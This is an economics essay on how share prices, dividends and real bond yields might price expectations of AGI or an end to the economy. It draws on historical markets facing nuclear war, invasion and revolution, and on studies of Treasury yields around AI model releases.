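| Years of payments before the end | Value compared with payments that last forever | Yearly payments that justify a price of $1.5 trillion |
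|---|---|---|
| 5 | 38% | $396 billion |
| 10 | 61% | $244 billion |
| 20 | 85% | $176 billion |
| Forever | 100% | $150 billion |

Ten years of payments provide most of such a company's value, so it would keep most of that value even with an end in 2036. But Anthropic, which the offering valued at about $1.5 trillion, earns far less than any figure in the last column. Mowshowitz reports that its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%. At that rate it would earn about $7 billion a year.

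Buyers are paying for growth. PitchBook (2026), which analyses private companies, calculated in June that the earlier valuation of $965 billion required 2030 revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion, at least five times the current rate, and gross margins of 40% to 50%. That implies a gross profit of $138 billion to $225 billion, from which Anthropic would still have to pay for most of its research and staff. If the economy ended in 2036, profits would have to keep growing quickly after 2030 to justify even the offering price.

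The profits also have to reach shareholders before the end. Mowshowitz titled one part of his reading "There Will Be No Dividends," and he estimates that the company has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power. A developer that spends everything it earns on the next model may be very profitable and still pay its shareholders nothing before AGI. A shareholder can sell to somebody else, but if everyone knows that the company will pay nothing before the end and that money will be useless afterwards, backward induction implies that nobody should buy the shares now.

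Managers could avoid this by paying dividends or buying back shares while money was still useful. But they would need some warning, and would have to stop investing just when a rival might be about to overtake them. Suppliers are in a better position because developers pay them now. In August 2026, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $96 billion, and its shareholders can receive the profits from those sales whether or not its customers ever build AGI.

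### A small chance that shares keep paying

Shareholders need not be confident that their claims will survive. The early share from before pays $4 a year until AGI, so at a discount rate of 5% it would be worth $80 if AGI never came. Suppose AGI raises the dividend to $40 a year forever if the company is still profitable, the owner still holds the share and money is still useful. Otherwise the owner gets nothing of use after AGI.

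If all this happens, the share is worth $40 ÷ 5% = $800 on the day AGI arrives. With a 10% yearly chance of AGI, a dollar paid on that day is worth 67 cents now. A 10% chance that the claim survives therefore adds 0.1 × 0.67 × $800, or about $53, to the $27 that the share's early dividends are worth. The total is $80, so this chance of survival restores all the value the share had lost.

| Chance that the claim survives AGI | 5% yearly chance of AGI | 10% | 20% |
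|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $40 | $27 | $16 |
| 5% | $60 | $53 | $48 |
| 10% | $80 | $80 | $80 |
| 25% | $140 | $160 | $176 |

If investors put the chance of survival at 10%, the price is $80 however soon they expect AGI, because a 10% chance of $40 is worth the same to them as the $4 they would otherwise have received. Investors who thought survival more likely than that would welcome news that AGI was coming sooner, and those who thought it less likely would sell.

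These prices assume that a dollar after AGI is as useful as a dollar today. If shareholders expect to consume twice as much and γ is 2, each dollar is a quarter as useful to them. With a 10% chance of survival and a 10% yearly chance of AGI, the share is then worth $40. It is also worth $40 if a dollar stays as useful as it is today but the discount rate rises to 20% after AGI. For shareholders who expect to be 50 times richer, the 10% chance of survival adds only two cents.

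The same calculation applies to taxes. If shareholders were sure to keep their claims but the government took 90% of every dividend after AGI, they would receive $4 a year per share, and the share would again be worth $80.

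## Markets that faced war, revolution and closure

Investors have often had to price the chance that their market would close for good, though not yet on the eve of AGI. Some feared nuclear war, and others lived in countries that invaders or revolutionaries were about to take over.

### Advice to buy

In March 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, Peter Berezin of the investment research firm BCA Research put the chance of a civilisation-ending nuclear war within a year at 10%. He still advised clients to be optimistic about shares over that year. He admitted that any such estimate had a "huge margin of error," according to The Week's *Threats of nuclear war are the last thing the economy needed*. BCA Research's earlier *Doomsday Risk* gave a 50% chance of doomsday by 2290, or about 0.25% a year.

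Berezin explained his reasoning in an interview, eFinancialCareers' *Ex-Goldman Sachs economist* (2022). In a nuclear war, he argued, shares would collapse along with everything else, and no investment could protect anyone. Investors should therefore prepare for the 90% of cases without one, in which he expected a crash as people became frightened, then a recovery.

The LessWrong commenter thought that people who expect AGI should sell shares, while Berezin told people who feared nuclear war to buy them. Both assumed that payoffs after AGI or a nuclear war would not count. Their advice differs because Berezin meant ordinary shares, which pay if there is no war, and the commenter meant AI shares, which pay the most once AGI has arrived.

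Suppose a bond, an ordinary share and an AI share all cost the same. If the economy continues, the bond pays $100, the ordinary share $110 and the AI share $60. If it ends, the AI share pays $1,000 and the others pay nothing. An investor who ignores payoffs after the end should buy the ordinary share and sell the AI share. This holds whether the chance that the economy ends is 1% or 50%, because that chance cancels out of the comparison, as it does out of relative prices in Andrews and Farboodi's proof.

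Berezin went further and told investors that, from a purely financial point of view, they should largely ignore existential risk. Willem Buiter, a former chief economist of Citigroup, objected in the Daily Maverick. He argued that a nuclear war would stop dividends, so a higher chance of war lowers a share's fair price even if war never comes. If investors underestimated that chance, shares were overpriced, in what Buiter called an "apocalypse-denial bubble," and could fall when investors noticed the danger.

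Berezin's argument helps investors choose between assets, and Buiter's helps them decide how much to pay. If there is a 10% chance that the economy ends this year and no danger afterwards, every later payment should lose about 10% of its value. Investors who buy at the reduced price gain about 11% if the danger passes. If prices have not yet fallen, buyers cannot expect that gain, and they would lose money in a later panic. Anyone who shared Berezin's forecast of a crash and a recovery would have done better to sell first and buy back after the crash.

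Berezin did buy a couple of bottles of potassium iodide, which might be useful in a war because it protects the thyroid gland from radioactive iodine. His pharmacy soon sold out, and sellers on Amazon were asking ten times the usual price. Like a place in one of Hanson's refuges, the pills have value because some people might survive.

### The Cuban missile crisis

On the evening of 22 October 1962, President Kennedy told Americans on television that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. The next day the Dow Jones index of American shares fell 10.54 points, its biggest drop in four months, as Time reported. In London, gold reached its highest price of the year, and speculators bid up sugar, grain and copper.

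American shares fell only slightly for a crisis that could have destroyed the United States. Białkowski and Ronn (2014), in *Financial Markets in the Face of the Apocalypse*, put the largest decline in American shares during the Cuban Missile Crisis at 4.7%. Burdekin and Siklos (2022), in *Armageddon and the Stock Market*, found that American shares had fallen further on single days in May and June 1962, for no clear reason. They also found that Canadian shares fell further on eleven other days in the early 1960s, and that Mexican shares rose on 23 October.

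Lars Christensen, an analyst at Danske Bank, took the market's calm during the Cuban missile crisis as a sign that the threat was less grave than people remember. In City A.M.'s *The S&P500 says the Cuban missile crisis never happened*, he says he would have expected shares to "drop like a stone" on the brink of all-out war. But if investors see a 5% chance that everyone will die within two weeks, and no danger after that, shares should fall by only 5%. Econlib (2017) warns against taking comfort in small market reactions to the risk of apocalypse, because repeated small risks add up. If each of fourteen crises carried a 5% risk, there would be about an even chance that at least one was fatal.

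Fear of a smaller war might also have lowered share prices, so the 4.7% fall is not itself an estimate of the risk. Government debt allows a more precise test. A 1% chance of an end within days should lower the price of every later payment by 1%. That adds about 2 percentage points to the yearly yield on a six-month Treasury bill but only about 0.1 points to the yield on a ten-year bond, so the gap between the two yields should have narrowed by almost 2 points.

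Burdekin and Siklos found that the gaps between long-term and short-term yields were fairly steady during the crisis, apart from some sharp one-day rises, especially in the gap between ten-year and six-month yields. Fear of annihilation should have narrowed the gaps. The rises fit better with investors moving money into short-term bills for safety, as they might before an ordinary disaster. That buying could also have hidden the effect of a small fear of annihilation, so the test does not rule one out.

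In their simplest test, Burdekin and Siklos found no significant change in share returns over the thirteen days of the crisis. Using a model that allows for calm and turbulent periods, they estimated that daily American returns were about 0.4 percentage points lower during the crisis. They also found that uncertainty reduced returns more than twice as much on the worst 1% of days as on the worst 10%, which they regard as their most convincing evidence.

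That last result is weak evidence about the crisis. It is based on 559 trading days between 1962 and 1965, so the worst 1% is about six days, and the period includes Kennedy's assassination. Burdekin and Siklos also had no independent measure of uncertainty, so they calculated one from the pattern of share returns over three days.

They suggest that prices moved so little partly because nobody could profit from betting on annihilation. Prices can fall without such bets if people spend their money instead of investing it. But in October 1962 people had less than a week after Kennedy's speech to do this, and few can change how they live that quickly. They would have more time to do so if the fear lasted for years.

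### Fear of war and saving

In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986), the economist Joel Slemrod argued that a greater threat of war shortens the future people plan for, and so makes them less willing to put off spending. He tested this on the Cold War by adding measures of how threatened people felt to a standard equation for predicting American saving.

Slemrod (1990) then compared nineteen rich countries in *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*, using surveys from 1981 to 1984. After allowing for other influences on saving, the private saving rate was 4.1 percentage points lower where an extra 10% of the population thought a world war likely.

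This estimate is probably too large to be the effect of fear alone. If a tenth of the population earned a tenth of all income and accounted for the whole drop, their saving would have to fall by 41% of their income. Most people save far less than that, so they would have to borrow or spend what they already had. One or two unusual countries can also produce a pattern in a sample of only nineteen. According to a research grant summary on Grantome, the United States had exceptionally high expectations of nuclear war and one of the lowest saving rates. Americans may have saved little for other reasons, such as easy credit.

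Comparing people within one country avoids some of these problems. In *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, Russett and Slemrod analysed telephone surveys from April and October 1990, as the Cold War was ending. People who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to be saving, and planned to save less. This held after the researchers adjusted for many demographic, economic and psychological differences. But they could not assign fear at random, and people with no money to save may also take a darker view of the world.

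Burdekin and Siklos cite another sign that people changed their plans. Nine months after the missile crisis, birth rates rose in the American states closest to Cuba. Raschky and Wang attribute this to people caring less about the future when they might soon die. The effect was tiny, at nearly 0.2 extra children per thousand women in Florida.

The saving studies support one step in the argument that fear of an end raises interest rates, but none of them measured interest rates. The grant summary describes the earlier evidence as supportive but not conclusive.

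### Markets before an invasion

One LessWrong reader wondered whether American share prices ever reflected the possibility of a Soviet conquest. Conquest differs from nuclear war because the losers may still be able to spend their money elsewhere. Białkowski and Ronn studied share prices, measured in dollars, in four European countries that faced conquest in the Second World War.

| Country | What happened | Fall in share prices |
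|---|---|---|
| Poland | Germany invaded in September 1939, and the market stayed shut for half a century | 23% |
| France | Germany won in June 1940, and trading resumed under the new regime in 1941 | 23% |
| Sweden | Stayed neutral and kept its independence | 36% |
| Britain | Fought on and kept its independence | 55% |

Shares fell furthest in the two countries that survived. British shares hit their lowest point in July 1940, after France surrendered, then more than doubled by the end of the war in Europe. Polish investors had no such recovery. On the day of the invasion, Poland's most popular newspaper still told readers that Germany and its allies could not win.

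Trading on the French exchange stopped at the end of May 1940, a few days before the final German offensive and about two weeks before Paris fell. Prices therefore could not reflect the worst news as it arrived, when they would have been most informative.

A Polish investor who foresaw defeat could have sold shares, bought dollars and spent them abroad, though perhaps at considerable cost. So the argument that nobody profits from predicting the end does not apply to Poland. Still, it is hard to conclude that Polish investors were careless. A 23% fall could have been reasonable if they saw a one-in-four chance of losing everything, and we can't judge from a single outcome whether that estimate was too low.

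Investors may also have expected to keep their shares after a defeat. Białkowski and Ronn treat French shares as worthless from the surrender onward, because people without civil rights cannot be sure of keeping anything they own. They acknowledge an economic historian's objection that only part of the French population lost its rights.

A larger study found slightly more evidence of foresight among investors. Philippe Jorion and William Goetzmann collected prices from 39 markets over most of the twentieth century. Markets that disappeared had fallen by 27% in the year before, compared with 16% for those that closed and later recovered, according to *A Century of Global Stock Markets* (1997), a summary from the American National Bureau of Economic Research. But only a handful of markets disappeared, so the difference could easily be chance.

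The two largest revolutions, in Russia and China, provide even less evidence about share prices because their stock exchanges closed. Almost every exchange in the world closed when the First World War began in 1914, to stop a panic. St Petersburg's reopened in 1917 and shut again soon after the October Revolution, according to Global Financial Data's *World War 1 and Global Stock Markets*. The Shanghai exchange closed when Japanese troops arrived in December 1941. It reopened in 1946 but stopped trading three years later, and Communist forces took the city in May 1949. The new governments paid shareholders nothing for their losses. An investor who plans to sell AI shares shortly before the economy ends is also relying on the exchange to stay open.

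### Bonds that a revolution cancelled

Russian government bonds traded abroad, so they still had market prices after the revolution. On 8 February 1918 the Soviet government cancelled all the Tsars' debts. The next day, a bond from 1906 still sold in Paris for 55% of its face value. Oosterlinck (2004), in *Why Do Investors Still Hope?*, found that it never fell below 45% before the end of 1919 and reached 62.5% that October.

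Buyers of Russian bonds during the civil war could hope for money from several sources. The Bolsheviks might lose to opponents who had promised to honour the debt. New countries such as Poland and the Baltic states might have to take over a share of it. The French government might also compensate bondholders, because it had encouraged its citizens to buy the bonds, and 1.6 million of those citizens declared holdings in 1919.

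Investors in Russian bonds had some reason for hope from earlier defaults. When Mexico refused in 1864 to recognise debts that France had helped to raise, the French government repaid its citizens about half of what they had invested. Portugal repudiated a set of bonds in 1834 and reached an agreement with the holders in 1891. Suppose a buyer in 1918 expected nothing from the Bolsheviks, but was sure that France would again pay half and saw a one-in-ten chance that a new Russian government would pay the rest. Ignoring any delay, the bond would be worth 50% + 5% = 55% of its face value to that buyer.

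The price broadly followed the course of the civil war. It rose in October 1919, when anti-Bolshevik armies reached the suburbs of Petrograd and the city of Orel, and fell after they lost. It also jumped 5.3% on the day in September 1918 that Ukraine's short-lived government promised to pay some of the interest, although the Allies began their final offensive against Germany that day too.

These prices may overstate the bonds' value. Nobody recorded how many bonds changed hands, and in December 1917 a French financial paper reported that sellers could not find any buyers. Someone selling a large holding might have received much less than the quoted price.

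In *Hope Springs Eternal*, Oosterlinck and Landon-Lane (2006) used a statistical model to separate news about the Russian debt from general movements in the French market. They concluded that the debt's price mainly reflected extreme events that investors expected but that never happened. Economists call this a peso problem, in which a price that correctly allows for a rare event looks wrong in any period when the event does not occur.

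The bondholders lost money, but they were not necessarily irrational. According to *Russian loans never die* (Toussaint, 2017), some of their bonds were still being traded in the 1990s. Like the late share in an AI company, a cancelled bond can be worth buying for a small chance of payment, if somebody may be left to pay and the owner will still want the money.

### Returns in the markets that lasted

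Investors usually judge shares by their past returns in countries such as the United States, where the market never closed for good. This survivorship bias makes shares look better than they were for investors who did not know in advance which markets would last.

Suppose 100 countries each have a stock market that earns 7% a year while it is open but has a 1% chance each year of losing everything. An investor should expect 0.99 × 1.07 − 1, or about 5.9% a year. After 75 years, about 47 of the markets remain. A historian who studies only those 47 finds a return of 7% and misses the losses of the other 53.

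Survivorship bias also affects markets that fall gradually. In a model by Brown, Goetzmann and Ross, described in NBER's *Stock Markets, Behavior, and the Limits of History*, prices move randomly around an upward trend, and any market that falls below a certain level closes. The surviving markets show higher returns than investors could have expected at the start. Raising the closing level widens this gap because more of the unlucky markets drop out.

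*Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century* (Jorion and Goetzmann, 1999) found that American share prices rose by 4.3% a year after inflation between 1921 and 1996, while the median for the other countries was 0.8%. Excluding dividends, $1 grows over 75 years to about $24 at the American rate and $1.80 at the median rate. Part of that gap may reflect faster American growth rather than survivorship.

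The world indexes in the 1997 version of the study give a more direct estimate. One index, which counted each market only since its last break, rose by 5.35% a year. Another, which included the vanished markets at an assumed loss of half their value, rose by 4.74% a year. Over 75 years, $1 would grow to about $50 at the first rate and about $32 at the second.

The result depends on the value assumed for shares in a closed market. In the 1999 version, Jorion and Goetzmann assumed a 75% loss for markets that never reopened, and for temporary closures they linked the prices from before and after. Białkowski and Ronn instead assumed a total loss whenever a country's people lost their basic rights. From 1921 to 1996, $1 spread across markets outside the United States grew to $102 by the first method and $47 by the second, before adjusting for inflation. The second method exaggerates the loss for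 anyone who kept their shares through an occupation, and the first understates it for anyone whose shares the occupiers took.

### Who was left to collect

In Poland, Russia and China, investors lost their payoff, but money kept its value. Those markets are therefore more like a future in which governments seize AI companies than one in which AGI kills everyone or makes money useless.

The safety of many buyers also matters. A Polish investor who expected to die in the war might have put almost no value on a dollar due in 1950, but an American could still hope to collect it, and would have been willing to buy the Polish government's dollar bonds if they became cheap enough. Those bonds fell by only 21% before the invasion. Outsiders could not support prices in this way if investors expected human extinction, which no one would survive, or unlimited plenty, in which no one would want the money.

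Nuclear war comes closer to a true end, but every record of it comes from a world where it did not happen. In the earlier example with a 4% yearly hazard, lenders would collect an extra 4 points of interest as long as the end did not come. After fifty such years, a historian might easily conclude that the lenders had worried too much, even if they had estimated the danger exactly right.

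## What bond yields and share prices have shown about AI

Lenders who fear that the economy could end should charge more interest while it lasts. Bond yields can therefore provide evidence about an event that has never happened, provided that real interest rates do rise with expected growth and expected danger.

### Growth and interest rates across countries

Chow and colleagues tested the link between real interest rates and economic growth on two sets of data. The first came from bonds whose payments rise with inflation, so their yields measure the real interest rate directly. It covered the United States since 1999, Australia since 1995, Canada since 1991 and Britain since 1985. When the real yield was high at the end of a year, the economy tended to grow faster over the next 10, 15 or 20 years.

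This evidence is weaker than the number of points on the charts suggests, because the decades they cover overlap. The decade that starts in 2000 shares nine of its ten years with the decade that starts in 2001, and American data that end in 2022 contain only two decades that don't overlap. Chow and colleagues acknowledge the problem and call these correlations suggestive.

The second dataset covers 89 countries over about 30 years. Few of those countries have inflation-linked bonds, so Chow and colleagues estimated real interest rates by subtracting professional forecasters' expected inflation from ordinary bond yields. They also checked whether real rates changed when forecasts of long-term growth changed, and whether real rates rose after bursts of valuable patents, which should raise expected growth for reasons unrelated to interest rates. They report a clear positive link in each case.

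Earlier studies had found a weak or negative link between real interest rates and economic growth. Many of them used short-term rates, which can mislead because a central bank that sets rates too high slows the economy for a year or two. Others estimated expected inflation from past inflation. Andrews and Farboodi report that the June 2026 version of the work by Chow and colleagues still finds a positive correlation between real rates and both expected growth and the growth that followed.

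Using this link to forecast AGI requires a large extrapolation. Chow and colleagues define aligned transformative AI as technology that makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year. No large economy has ever grown that fast for a decade. The data support the direction of the effect, but the estimate of its size at 30% growth comes from the equation.

Even if the equation is right, a low interest rate shows only that investors are not confident of a boom. Suppose growth is 2% a year for ten years, then either stays at 2% or jumps to 30%. With γ at 1 and impatience at 1%, the yield on a thirty-year real bond depends on the chance of the jump as follows.

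| Chance that growth jumps to 30% after ten years | Thirty-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.00% |
| 10% | 3.35% |
| 20% | 3.74% |
| 50% | 5.30% |
| 100% | 21.67% |

If the boom comes, people will consume almost 500 times as much by the time the bond pays, so an extra dollar will be worth almost nothing to them. Nearly all of the bond's price therefore comes from the futures without a boom. A 20% chance of a boom lowers the price by about 20%, as a 20% chance of extinction would. Spread over thirty years, that loss adds only 0.74 percentage points to the yearly yield.

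A small change in impatience can offset an effect of that size. If impatience were zero instead of 1%, a thirty-year yield of 3% would imply about a one-in-four chance of the boom. So low real rates are good evidence that investors did not think explosive growth was nearly certain, but weak evidence that they gave it no chance.

### Real yields in 2026

Real yields have risen a lot since people began debating Chow and colleagues' argument. In a podcast recorded in March 2026, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's hopes for growth were not showing up in interest rates (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026). The table gives the yield on ten-year TIPS, which are American government bonds that protect the owner against inflation.

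| Date | Ten-year real yield |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | 2.06% |
| 13 July 2026 | 2.36% |
| 6 November 2026 | 2.63% |
| 16 November 2026 | 2.92% |
| 2 December 2026 | 2.91% |
| 4 December 2026 | 2.90% |

The July figures come from YCharts' *10 Year Real Treasury Rate* (2026), which gives a long-term average of 0.99%. Thirty-year TIPS yielded more than 3% in mid-August, close to the highest yield since the 2008 financial crisis, according to a Chinese news report, 金融界's *AI基建债券“吸金黑洞”推升实际收益率* (2026).

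Forecasters moved their expected dates for AGI much earlier during the autumn. On 10 November the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, announced that everyone who had worked on its latest update thought that AI capable of replacing the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed its development. The ten-year real yield rose from 2.63% four days before the announcement to 2.92% six days after it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026).

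The direction of the rise fits the theory, but it is weak evidence because yields change by this much for many reasons. About half of the rise had gone by 22 November (Lange, 2026, *10-Year TIPS Pay 2.77% Above Inflation. Here's How Dividend Stocks Compare*), but that half had returned by 2 December (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*). The rise was also small compared with the change in the forecasts. If fear of an end caused all of it, an extra 0.29 points a year would mean that investors' estimate of the chance of an end within ten years had risen by about 3 percentage points.

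Vizer (2026), in *10-Year Treasury Yield History*, calculates that the ordinary ten-year yield rose by 0.90 percentage points in the year to 4 December, and that all of the increase was in the real yield. The inflation rate that would make ordinary bonds and TIPS equally profitable fell. Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, had found in September that most of the rise since February was in the real yield. These findings rule out fear of inflation as the main cause, but leave several others possible.

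*AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) connects heavy borrowing by AI companies and governments with the highest real yields in more than a decade across major economies. By mid-August 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had sold almost $220 billion of bonds that year, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. Such borrowing could raise real yields even if lenders had never thought about AGI, because companies building data centres have to outbid other borrowers.

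The economist Robin Brooks blames rising yields on the American budget deficit rather than on AI building. His evidence in *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?* (Brooks, 2026) is the national balance of saving and investment, where government borrowing looks large by historical standards and company borrowing does not. He called the first week of November a natural experiment, because AI shares fell that week when investors feared tighter rules on data centres. If AI building had been driving yields up, yields should have dropped too, but *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (Brooks, 2026) found essentially no change. One week is a short test, and other news could have pushed yields up at the same time.

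Others see the rise in yields as good news. In *Rising Bond Yields Are Good, Actually*, Klein (2026) thinks traders have become more confident about growth. He notes that American incomes and spending were rising by about 7% a year before adjusting for inflation. Strategists at the bank ING attribute about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly through expectations of faster growth, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). If the same fraction applied to the year's rise of 0.90 percentage points, AI would account for about 0.18 points.

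The long-term yield is roughly the average short-term rate investors expect, plus a term premium, the extra return they want for tying up their money. Higher expected growth or a greater danger that the economy will end should raise expected short-term rates, while doubts about government finances should mostly raise the term premium. EconoTimes' *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (2026) reports a comparison by the housing economist Tom Lawler of three models that separate the two. In all three, expected short-term rates account for much of the 2026 rise, though the estimated contribution of the term premium varies. This counts somewhat against Brooks, but investors may only have expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates.

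### Bond yields around the release of AI models

Changes in yields around a single announcement are unreliable evidence because so much else happens in the same week. Andrews and Farboodi average over many announcements, hoping that unrelated news will cancel out. They use the dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI released major models, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The 31 releases fall on 30 dates because GPT-4 and the first Claude came out on the same day.

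Yields fell on average after new AI models were released. The fall exceeded 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and lasted about six weeks. A fall of 0.1 points adds about 2% to the price of a bond that makes a single payment in twenty years. Yields fell on both ordinary Treasuries and inflation-protected ones (TIPS). Chow and colleagues would predict the opposite if the new models led investors to expect faster growth or extinction.

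Yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that news leaked, because some outsiders try models early. The evaluation group METR, for example, had a version of GPT-4.5 a week before the public did. They therefore measure the change in yields over two windows, 15 and 30 trading days on either side of a release. Because the windows often overlap, especially in 2025, which had 16 release dates, they use a regression to divide each day's change among the releases near it.

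To test whether chance could explain the falls, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with dates picked at random within each year. In a second test, they kept the gaps between the releases but moved the whole series of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. This allows for laboratories that rush out models in response to each other, but it requires dropping the releases after early July 2025.

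The results are p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if releases had no effect on yields, so a small p-value is evidence of an effect. Testing many bonds will probably produce a small p-value for at least one of them by luck, and the figures below are corrected for this.

| Releases | Random dates, 15 days | Random dates, 30 days | Shifted yields, 15 days | Shifted yields, 30 days |
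|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 dates | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 "faster" dates | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 "slower" dates | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The last two rows divide the releases by how forecasts on Metaculus moved around them. Andrews and Farboodi count a release as "faster" if the median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier, and as "slower" if it moved later. Yields fell clearly around the faster releases and did not change significantly around the slower ones.

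The evidence from all 30 dates together is moderate. The correction accounts for the number of bonds but not for the choice between two windows. Andrews and Farboodi note that doubling the smaller p-value allows for that choice. This gives 0.078 for the random-date test, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. The same calculation for the faster releases gives 0.014.

The contrast between the two groups could still be luck, since one group can show a statistically significant effect and the other not, even if they differ little. A third test addresses this by ranking all the releases. Over the 15-day window, yields fell most around the releases where the forecast moved earliest (corrected p = 0.003). Over the 30-day window, the pattern is not statistically significant (p = 0.441).

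Andrews and Farboodi also tested how robust the result was. They left out every possible set of one, two or three dates in turn, including the date in March 2023 that came four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. They adjusted for economic surprises, market volatility and the tone of the news. They also drew their random dates from days with central bank meetings, technology conferences or inflation figures. Yields still fell around the faster releases each time, though some of the results were no longer statistically significant. The main weakness is still the small sample. The releases of 2026 would make a good test because the original analysis did not include them.

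### Why a smaller chance of an end cannot be the whole explanation

In the model with an end date, a fall in yields could mean investors think an end has become less likely. Andrews and Farboodi check this by comparing the prices of Treasuries and TIPS that pay on the same date. If only the chance of an end had changed, the ratio of the two prices would have stayed the same.

Treasuries did become more expensive relative to TIPS at long maturities, and the change was at least marginally significant from nine years upwards. Investors must therefore have changed some belief about the futures in which money still matters. That belief was probably about inflation, since lower expected inflation makes a fixed number of dollars more valuable. This fits the idea that AI will make goods cheaper.

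The test rejects the simplest explanation, in which the end became less likely and nothing else changed. It does not rule out a change in the chance of an end alongside the change in inflation. The ratio could also move if the end became less likely and the futures that took its place had unusually low inflation.

### How much investors would have to have changed their minds

Andrews and Farboodi also calculate how large a change in beliefs would produce the falls in yields. They look at the interest rates that TIPS prices imply for periods more than ten years away, when AI's long-run effects should dominate. These rates fell by 0.098 percentage points per release, compared with ordinary dates.

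The interest-rate equation adds γ times growth to the hazard. With γ at 2, a fall of 0.098 points means that investors lowered their estimate of annual growth by 0.049 points, their estimate of the yearly hazard by 0.098 points, or some of each. Greater uncertainty about growth would also lower rates, but it would lower the most distant rates the most, and Andrews and Farboodi found almost no such pattern.

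Over 30 releases, these small changes add up to a fall of 1.47 percentage points in expected growth or 2.93 points in the yearly hazard. A hazard can't fall below zero, so if fear of an end explained everything, investors in 2022 must have expected a yearly hazard of at least 2.93% from the 2030s onwards, or about a one-in-four chance of an end in each decade. They must also have lowered that estimate each time a laboratory released a better model. The growth explanation is not much easier to believe, because an investor who expected 2% growth in 2022 would now expect about 0.5%.

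Adding up the falls in yields assumes that nothing between the releases pushed beliefs the other way, which may be wrong. Andrews and Farboodi call the magnitudes large and the economic model's assumptions implausible. They take the falls as evidence that investors consider transformative AI a serious possibility, since releases of AI models seem to affect bonds that have no direct connection with AI. This conclusion is reasonable if the falls are real, but it does not establish whether investors expect AI to make them richer, make them poorer or kill them.

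### Why good news about AI might lower yields

Yields could fall for three other reasons even if investors expect faster growth. In Maresca's 2026 model, the people who set the price of safe bonds lose from AI and save to protect themselves. In Caballero's model, the owners of AI grow richer and save much of what they gain. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig, proposes that faster growth makes American government debt safer.

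The third explanation depends on how taxes and spending respond to growth. If productivity grew by 0.1 percentage points less each year for ten years, the American government would collect $572 billion less in taxes, but its mandatory spending would fall by only $43 billion. Faster growth raises revenue more than spending, because tax revenue rises with incomes while much of the spending depends on how many people are old or ill. This leaves most of the extra revenue for the people who hold the debt.

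With half a point of extra growth a year, debt would reach about 124% of the economy by 2055 instead of 172%. Kung and Paron calculate that an extra tenth of a point would raise the value of the debt by $1.3 trillion, and that ordinary yields would fall by about 0.7 points if markets priced this in fully. An average fall of 0.1 points around a model release would then require investors to expect only about 0.014 points more growth a year, which is a much more believable change in expectations than the ones above.

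Other estimates of the effect are far smaller. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) estimates that an extra 2 points of growth lowers the default risk premium by 0.2 to 0.4 points. At that rate, lowering yields by 0.1 points would take 0.5 to 1 point of extra growth. The two estimates do not measure quite the same thing, since Kung and Paron also count lower inflation, a lower term premium and the value people place on holding safe bonds. But the gap is so wide that Kung and Paron's figure of 0.7 points is somewhat suspect.

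Some direct evidence also counts against safer debt as the main explanation. Investors can buy insurance against an American government default, and its price should fall if the debt becomes safer. Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in the price of five-year insurance around model releases, although five-year bond yields fell. The explanation also depends on politics, since Congress might give the extra revenue away in tax cuts, as it did with the surpluses of the late 1990s.

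None of the three explains why yields fell after good news about AI but failed to rise after bad news. Andrews and Farboodi think the bad news may not have been very bad. Forecasters on Metaculus also estimate the probability that AI will match human intelligence before 2040. That probability rose even around the slower releases, by 0.5 percentage points on average, compared with 1.3 points around the faster ones. Most of this movement happened in 2022 and 2023, because the forecast was above 95% from late 2023 and had little room to rise. The explanation therefore helps little in explaining the later releases, which make up most of the sample.

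### Open and closed models

All the flagship models in the main sample are closed, meaning users can access them only through the company that made them. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) added open models, which anyone can download and run, such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. It covers 47 releases, 23 of open models and 24 of closed ones.

Long-term yields fell by about 0.1 points over the 15-day window around the typical closed release, as in the original study. They rose by about the same amount around the typical open release. When Björkegren combined the two groups, the effect was roughly zero.

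This makes the size of the original estimates much less puzzling. Björkegren calculates that they implied the releases of 2023 and 2024 alone had lowered long-term yields by 1.5 percentage points, when the average yield was about 4.25%. If open releases push yields back up, investors need not have changed their minds much overall.

It creates another puzzle, because open and closed models use similar technology. Björkegren looked for other differences that might explain the result, but found no meaningful effect from how good a model was, how far it lagged behind the best one, or whether a Chinese company had made it. He also found none from whether Metaculus forecasts had moved earlier or later, which conflicts with the split between faster and slower releases in Andrews and Farboodi. The two studies use different samples and somewhat different methods, so either pattern might be due to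 chance.

Perhaps investors care about who will profit. A better closed model mainly enriches the shareholders of the company that owns it, who are likely to save their gains, and saving lowers interest rates. An open model lets thousands of companies use AI cheaply, which may spread the gains to people who will spend them. Companies may also borrow to run open models on their own computers. This would fit the explanations based on inequality and saving better than the one based on safer government debt, since growth from open models should also raise tax revenue.

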